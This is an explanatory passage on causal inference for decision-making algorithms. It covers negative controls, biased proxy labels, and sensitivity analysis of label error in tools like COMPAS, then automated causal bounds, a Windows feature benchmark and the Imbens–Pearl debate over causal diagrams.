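Another test uses a negative control, an outcome that the decision can't affect. Suppose the clinic's programme has nothing to do with eye care, but among patients with the same claims history, 40% of those enrolled have an eye test that year, compared with 25% of the others. Some open path must connect enrolment with eye tests. Perhaps the doctor prefers to enrol patients who keep appointments. If keeping appointments also affects cost, the estimated effect of the programme on cost is confounded.

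Negative controls detect only the unrecorded factors that affect them. If the doctor enrolled patients who looked pale, and paleness had no connection with eye tests, the clinic would find no gap and might wrongly feel reassured. The clinic also has to be right to leave out an arrow from enrollment to eye tests. If a care manager reminded enrolled patients to have their eyes tested, there would be a gap even without confounding.

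### Proxies that share a blind spot

A developer who trains a model on one proxy and tests it on others also tests part of the causal diagram. If need causes cost, diagnoses and hospital stays, a model that captures need should predict all three. Guerdan and colleagues add a check called discriminant validity, which requires that predictions don't correlate with a conceptually distinct outcome. If a score for medical need predicts missed appointments better than it predicts illness, it may be measuring access to care.

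Agreement among proxies is weak evidence of their accuracy when they share a source of error. Suppose that 30 of every 100 people in each of two groups commit an offence, but police arrest 20 per 100 in the first group and 10 per 100 in the second. Half of those arrested in each group are convicted. A model trained on arrests will rate the first group as twice as risky, and a test on convictions will appear to confirm this, because 10 per 100 are convicted in the first group and 5 per 100 in the second. Convictions come after arrests in the diagram, so the difference in policing affects both. A confidential survey of offending could reveal the problem, provided both groups answered equally honestly.

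*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that White people in the United States are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, while Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crime, the limited evidence it cites suggests that differences in policing are not a major factor in arrests. Arrests may therefore be a reasonable proxy for some kinds of offending but a poor one for others.

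### How much label error would change the conclusion

When nobody can test an assumption, an analyst can turn to sensitivity analysis, which has three steps:

1. Choose a number that measures how far the assumption fails, with zero meaning that it holds.
2. For each value of that number, calculate every answer compatible with the records.
3. Find the smallest value at which the conclusion could change, and judge whether a failure that large is plausible.

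Fogliato and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that among people who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than White ones, and that among people who were rearrested, it had rated Black defendants as low-risk less often. Critics, who also used rearrest as the outcome, replied that the tool was well calibrated, and some observers attributed the unequal error rates to different rearrest rates in the two groups.

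Fogliato and colleagues vary the share of a group who reoffended without being caught. They call this share α, but here it is h because α already stands for a proxy's false positive rate. For simplicity, they assume that police arrest no innocent people and that the records for Black defendants are complete, so h applies only to White defendants.

Suppose a tool assessed 100 White defendants, and police later rearrested 40 of them. The tool had flagged 20 of those 40 as high-risk, and 15 of the other 60. The table shows what the tool's true error rates could be if some of those 60 had reoffended without being rearrested.

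| Hidden reoffenders | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 18% to 27% | 44% to 56% |
| 12 | 6% to 31% | 38% to 62% |
| 23 | 0% to 41% | 44% to 68% |

Suppose the tool's false positive rate for Black defendants is 40% and its false negative rate is 30%. The gap in false positive rates can close only if at least 23 of the 100 White defendants reoffended without being caught and the tool rated all or nearly all of them as low-risk. That would raise the false negative rate for White defendants to about 68% and widen the gap in false negative rates.

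Fogliato and colleagues prove a version of this for the real data, where the recorded rates for White defendants were 23% and 48%. Hidden reoffending among White defendants can't narrow both gaps at once. If h were 12%, both groups would reoffend at the same rate, but most ways of dividing the hidden reoffenders between high and low scores would make the gaps larger than recorded. Equal reoffending rates therefore wouldn't necessarily eliminate the disparities.

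The finding that COMPAS was well calibrated is more fragile. It could fail with h as low as 4%, and at 7% it might fail no matter how the hidden reoffenders were spread across the scores. On a second test, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough to make it fail if they all had the same score. The tool's AUC for White defendants was about 0.69 in the records, but with h at 12% it could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84.

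Label error can also explain an apparent bias. A score built from Pennsylvania sentencing data seemed to overestimate the risk of White offenders. That bias would vanish if 1,001 White reoffenders, or 6.9% of the total for that group, had escaped arrest. That number seems quite possible, though whether the bias would vanish also depends on how those people were spread across the scores.

### Several failures at once

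Real datasets seldom have only one problem. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, examined 14 datasets that researchers commonly use to test the fairness of algorithms. They judged that 69% had a proxy outcome, 85% were missing people or outcomes, and 85% had outcomes that the organisation's other policies, such as the interest rate on a loan, could change. About 60% had all three problems.

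Working out the possible answers by hand for each combination would be slow. *An Automated Approach to Causal Inference in Discrete Settings* (Duarte, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2023) presents autobounds, software that does this automatically when every recorded variable has a limited number of values. The user supplies a diagram, the quantity of interest, any further assumptions and the data, and the software returns the narrowest range that these inputs justify, or a single value if the quantity is identified.

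The software divides people into types according to how they would respond, like the four groups of defendants in the Utah trial. The average effect of a yes-or-no decision is the share of people who would have the outcome only with it, minus the share who would have the outcome only without it. The records limit these shares. For example, an enrolled patient who has the outcome can't be someone who would have it only without the programme. The software searches for combinations of shares that fit the records and the assumptions, and reports the smallest and largest effects they give. If no combination fits, the assumptions conflict with the data, so the search also tests the diagram.

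Fawkes and colleagues used this software to study fairness. They drew the diagram, chose a number for the size of each problem, added any other knowledge and computed the range of values the fairness measure could take. In one test, they trained a model on census data to satisfy equalised odds, which requires equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. They then allowed up to 5% of the labels to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing. Within those limits, the gap between the groups could be as large as the measure allows.

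A few wrong labels can greatly distort a group's measured error rate. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 people includes 100 from a minority group, ten of whom are labelled as having the outcome. The model flags exactly those ten, so its measured false negative rate for the group is zero. If those ten labels were wrong, and one of the 90 unflagged people really had the outcome, the true rate would be 100%. Those 11 wrong labels would be about 1% of the data.

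Such a concentration of errors is unlikely, and further assumptions can rule it out. In an analysis of COMPAS, Fawkes and colleagues removed the arrow from the recorded features to the proxy, while still assuming no false arrests. The chance of being caught then depends only on a reoffender's group. The reoffenders whom police caught are therefore like a random sample of all reoffenders in the group, and the tool's false negative rate is the same for both. Removing the arrow gave an exact answer instead of a range, but that answer could be wrong because it assumes that police watch all neighbourhoods equally closely within a group. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with few assumptions, then adding more to see which ones produce the result.

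Equal approval rates, which don't depend on outcomes, were the measure most robust to these problems, while measures of whether people with the same prediction have the same outcome rate were the least robust.

*A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (Duarte, 2026) extends the method so that an assumption can fail for a stated share of the population. One application uses a Brexit survey of 13,229 people. Respondents with a degree were 10.3 percentage points less likely to support leaving the European Union than those whose education ended with A-levels. If any confounding is possible, the effect of a degree could be anywhere from −56.8 to +43.2 points. This range must be 100 points wide because only one of each respondent's two potential outcomes is observed.

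Duarte then lets confounding affect only part of the population. The effect is certain to be negative as long as that part is below 6.5%. In a second application, letters that put social pressure on people to vote seemed to create a lasting habit of voting. That conclusion assumes that the letters didn't put anybody off voting, and it could fail if just 1.06% of people were put off. The calculation can't show whether that many people were likely to be put off, which depends on how annoying the letters were.

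What the number measures therefore matters, because someone has to judge which values are plausible. Jun and Zincenko (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders*, argue for a quantity with a clear practical meaning and use the number of unrecorded types of people, such as workers with different skill levels. In data on a job-training programme, assuming two types left only two possible values for the average effect, 0.28 and 0.56. With three or four types, their method gave a range no narrower than one that puts no limit on confounding. The method also assumes a particular shape for the distribution of outcomes within each type, although the paper discusses alternatives.

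Computing time is a practical constraint. The examples in the 2023 paper took seconds. In tests reported in *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026), autobounds took 5.5 seconds on one small diagram and reached a 25-second limit on another, though it had found the correct range by then. *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) warns that the computation such methods need can rise rapidly with more variables and categories. If a user stops autobounds early, the range it has reached is still valid but may be wider than necessary.

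### Simulations and a real benchmark

Researchers usually test corrections like those in earlier sections on simulated data, where they know the true answer. Guerdan and colleagues warn that this can create overconfidence, because researchers often design the simulation around the problem their method solves. A correction that assumes constant error rates will do well when the simulated error rates are constant. A fairer simulation would also let error rates vary, as in the earlier example of patients who lived far from the clinic.

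A real experiment is a harder test because its data were not generated to suit the method. Young and Dillon had two sets of data on Windows devices from December 2022. In the first, Microsoft switched on a new feature at random, so the data showed the feature's actual effect. In the second, users chose whether to turn it on, and 4.5% of devices had it. Heavy users were more likely to adopt the feature, so the second set had the kind of confounding that analysts face in practice.

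The standard methods worked for a general measure of device performance. Young and Dillon first removed devices that were almost certain to have the feature or almost certain not to. They then adjusted for recorded characteristics in five ways, including linear regression and a doubly robust estimator. All five 95% confidence intervals contained the experimental result. But with poorly tuned machine-learning models, the doubly robust estimate was no better than a raw comparison of users with and without the feature.

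No method came close to the true effect on the outcome that the feature was meant to change. The best estimate was a 54% fall in the probability of that outcome, when the true fall was 43%. The devices, the feature and the recorded characteristics were the same for both outcomes. Young and Dillon suspect that an unrecorded factor affects adoption and the targeted outcome but not general performance. An analyst therefore needs to consider the arrows from U separately for each outcome, because a method that works for one may fail for another.

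Sensitivity analysis was misleading about which estimate to trust. The table's second row shows the share of the remaining variation in both adoption and the outcome that an unrecorded factor would have to explain to reduce the estimated effect to zero.

| | General performance | Targeted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Did adjustment recover the experimental result? | Yes | No |
| Strength of unrecorded factor needed to cancel the effect | 1.31% | 74.8% |

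The accurate estimate looked fragile because the estimated effect was tiny, so even a weak confounder could have cancelled it. The biased estimate looked secure because the estimated effect was very large, but only its direction was right. If the feature were worth its cost only when the fall exceeded 50%, a company relying on the biased estimate would make the wrong decision, despite the reassuring 74.8%. Young and Dillon therefore recommend testing against values other than zero, such as the cost of the treatment. They also suggest checking how well the recorded features predict the outcome. Among devices with the new feature, the recorded features predicted the targeted outcome barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.54.

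Young and Dillon divided the devices into groups, and the estimates from the biased data ranked the groups by effect size in the same order as the experiment did. An organisation that only needed to know which groups would respond most could still have used those estimates.

### The dispute over diagrams

None of the five methods in that comparison needs a diagram, and many economists work without one. Imbens (2019) explains why in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*. Economists mostly use a few well-understood research designs with few variables, so they rarely need a general procedure for deciding what to adjust for. Some of their key assumptions concern the shape of an effect, such as the assumption that a letter makes nobody less likely to vote, and arrows don't show these. Imbens also objects that the leading books on diagrams rely on "toy models" and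 have no substantive empirical examples. The books start from a finished diagram and give little guidance on where it comes from or how to estimate anything from a limited sample.

He thinks causal diagrams can be a powerful way to illustrate assumptions and that they make some questions easier in models with many variables. He also thinks they should have had more influence in economics.

Pearl answered point by point in a blog post, *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics* (2020). He argues that people who use diagrams can write down an assumption about the shape of an effect in the same notation economists use, and that it is hard to tell good adjustment variables from bad ones without a diagram, even in familiar research designs. He concedes that there is "much truth" in the criticism about the lack of examples, but he blames economists for rejecting the tools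 and points out that diagrams became a second language in epidemiology.

Both are partly right about the shape of effects. Duarte uses a diagram to analyse voting, but has to state separately that the letters put nobody off voting, because no arrow can express that. Fawkes and colleagues partly answer the objection about examples by applying diagrams to 14 real datasets. But they use the same few diagrams throughout, and present them as plausible illustrations that won't suit every case. Imbens wanted diagrams of real problems that match the opinions of experts in the field, which is a more demanding standard.

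The review described earlier found that health researchers seldom cite evidence for the arrows in their diagrams, so readers usually can't tell whether another expert would have drawn the same diagram. The popularity of diagrams in epidemiology doesn't show that experts agree on the arrows. Measuring agreement directly would require several experts to diagram the same problem separately.

An organisation can do this on a small scale, and not every disagreement it finds will matter. Two loan officers might disagree about whether an applicant's occupation affects repayment directly or only through income. If the analyst adjusts for both, the estimate is the same either way. But if the officers disagree about whether applicants with good prospects tend to turn the bank down for a better offer, one officer's diagram allows an exact answer and the other's may allow only a range. The analyst should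 then report both results, and the bank could ask a sample of applicants who declined its offer where they borrowed instead.
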